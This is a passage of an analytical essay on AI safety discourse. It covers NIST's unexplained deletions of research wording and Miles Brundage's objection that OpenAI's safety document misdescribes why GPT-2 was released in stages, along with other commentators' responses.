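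The instruction doesn't show why officials wanted the words removed. They may have disliked the research, or thought the phrases would attract hostile attention from the new administration. The loss of the work on tracing content suggests that they wanted to change more than the vocabulary. NIST doesn't appear to have explained the deletions publicly. When it later reopened the research consortium to new members, it required existing members to sign an amendment agreeing to its changes. Scientists can therefore work under wording they had no part in choosing, so their use of it is weak evidence of their own motives.

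### Brundage and the history of GPT-2

Former employees can also say whether a company has described its past accurately. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, accused it of rewriting the history of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse, then released the model in stages over several months. Some researchers thought at the time that the company was exaggerating the danger to get publicity.

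OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap and now expects a series of gradual improvements. It argues that if AGI came suddenly, developers could learn about safety only by treating today's systems "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and adds, "This is the approach we took for GPT‑2".

Nolan reports that Brundage praised most of the document but rejected this passage. Brundage had taken part in the discussions about GPT-2, and said its gradual release "was 100% consistent" with OpenAI's current practice of releasing models and learning from their use. He said none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that would require "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone could delay a release.

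Other records give each side some support. Sutskever's 2016 email about "open" relies on a sudden leap, and Achiam testified that in 2018 OpenAI's staff didn't know whether one was possible, so the idea was familiar at the company before GPT-2. But OpenAI gives "concerns about malicious applications" as its reason for withholding the model. People can misuse a text generator whether or not AGI arrives suddenly, so Brundage's account of that decision is more convincing.

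The passage lowers the standing of one kind of safety measure without redefining "safety" outright, as in Stevenson's quasi-definition, because "outsized" makes a careful release sound excessively careful. OpenAI also presents releasing models as a way of making them safe, so a release can count as safety work where a delay once did. The argument has some basis, since companies do learn from how people use their products. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that the company seemed to be offering possible justifications for future actions that might not meet its past safety standards, and that it hadn't shown the new standards were better.

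Mowshowitz was less critical in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He disagreed with several of the company's assumptions but thought the document mostly very good. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI complained that the document overlooked considerations about alignment that OpenAI had explicitly acknowledged in the past. Such an omission is easier to check than a motive, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

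Brundage's evidence is strong for the 2019 discussions, which he took part in, but much weaker for the 2025 post, which was written after he left. He wrote that if he still worked at OpenAI, he would ask why the post was written that way and what the company hoped to achieve. OpenAI didn't respond to Nolan's request for comment. Its drafts of the post might show whether somebody chose "outsized" to make future releases easier to defend or misremembered why the company had held GPT-2 back.
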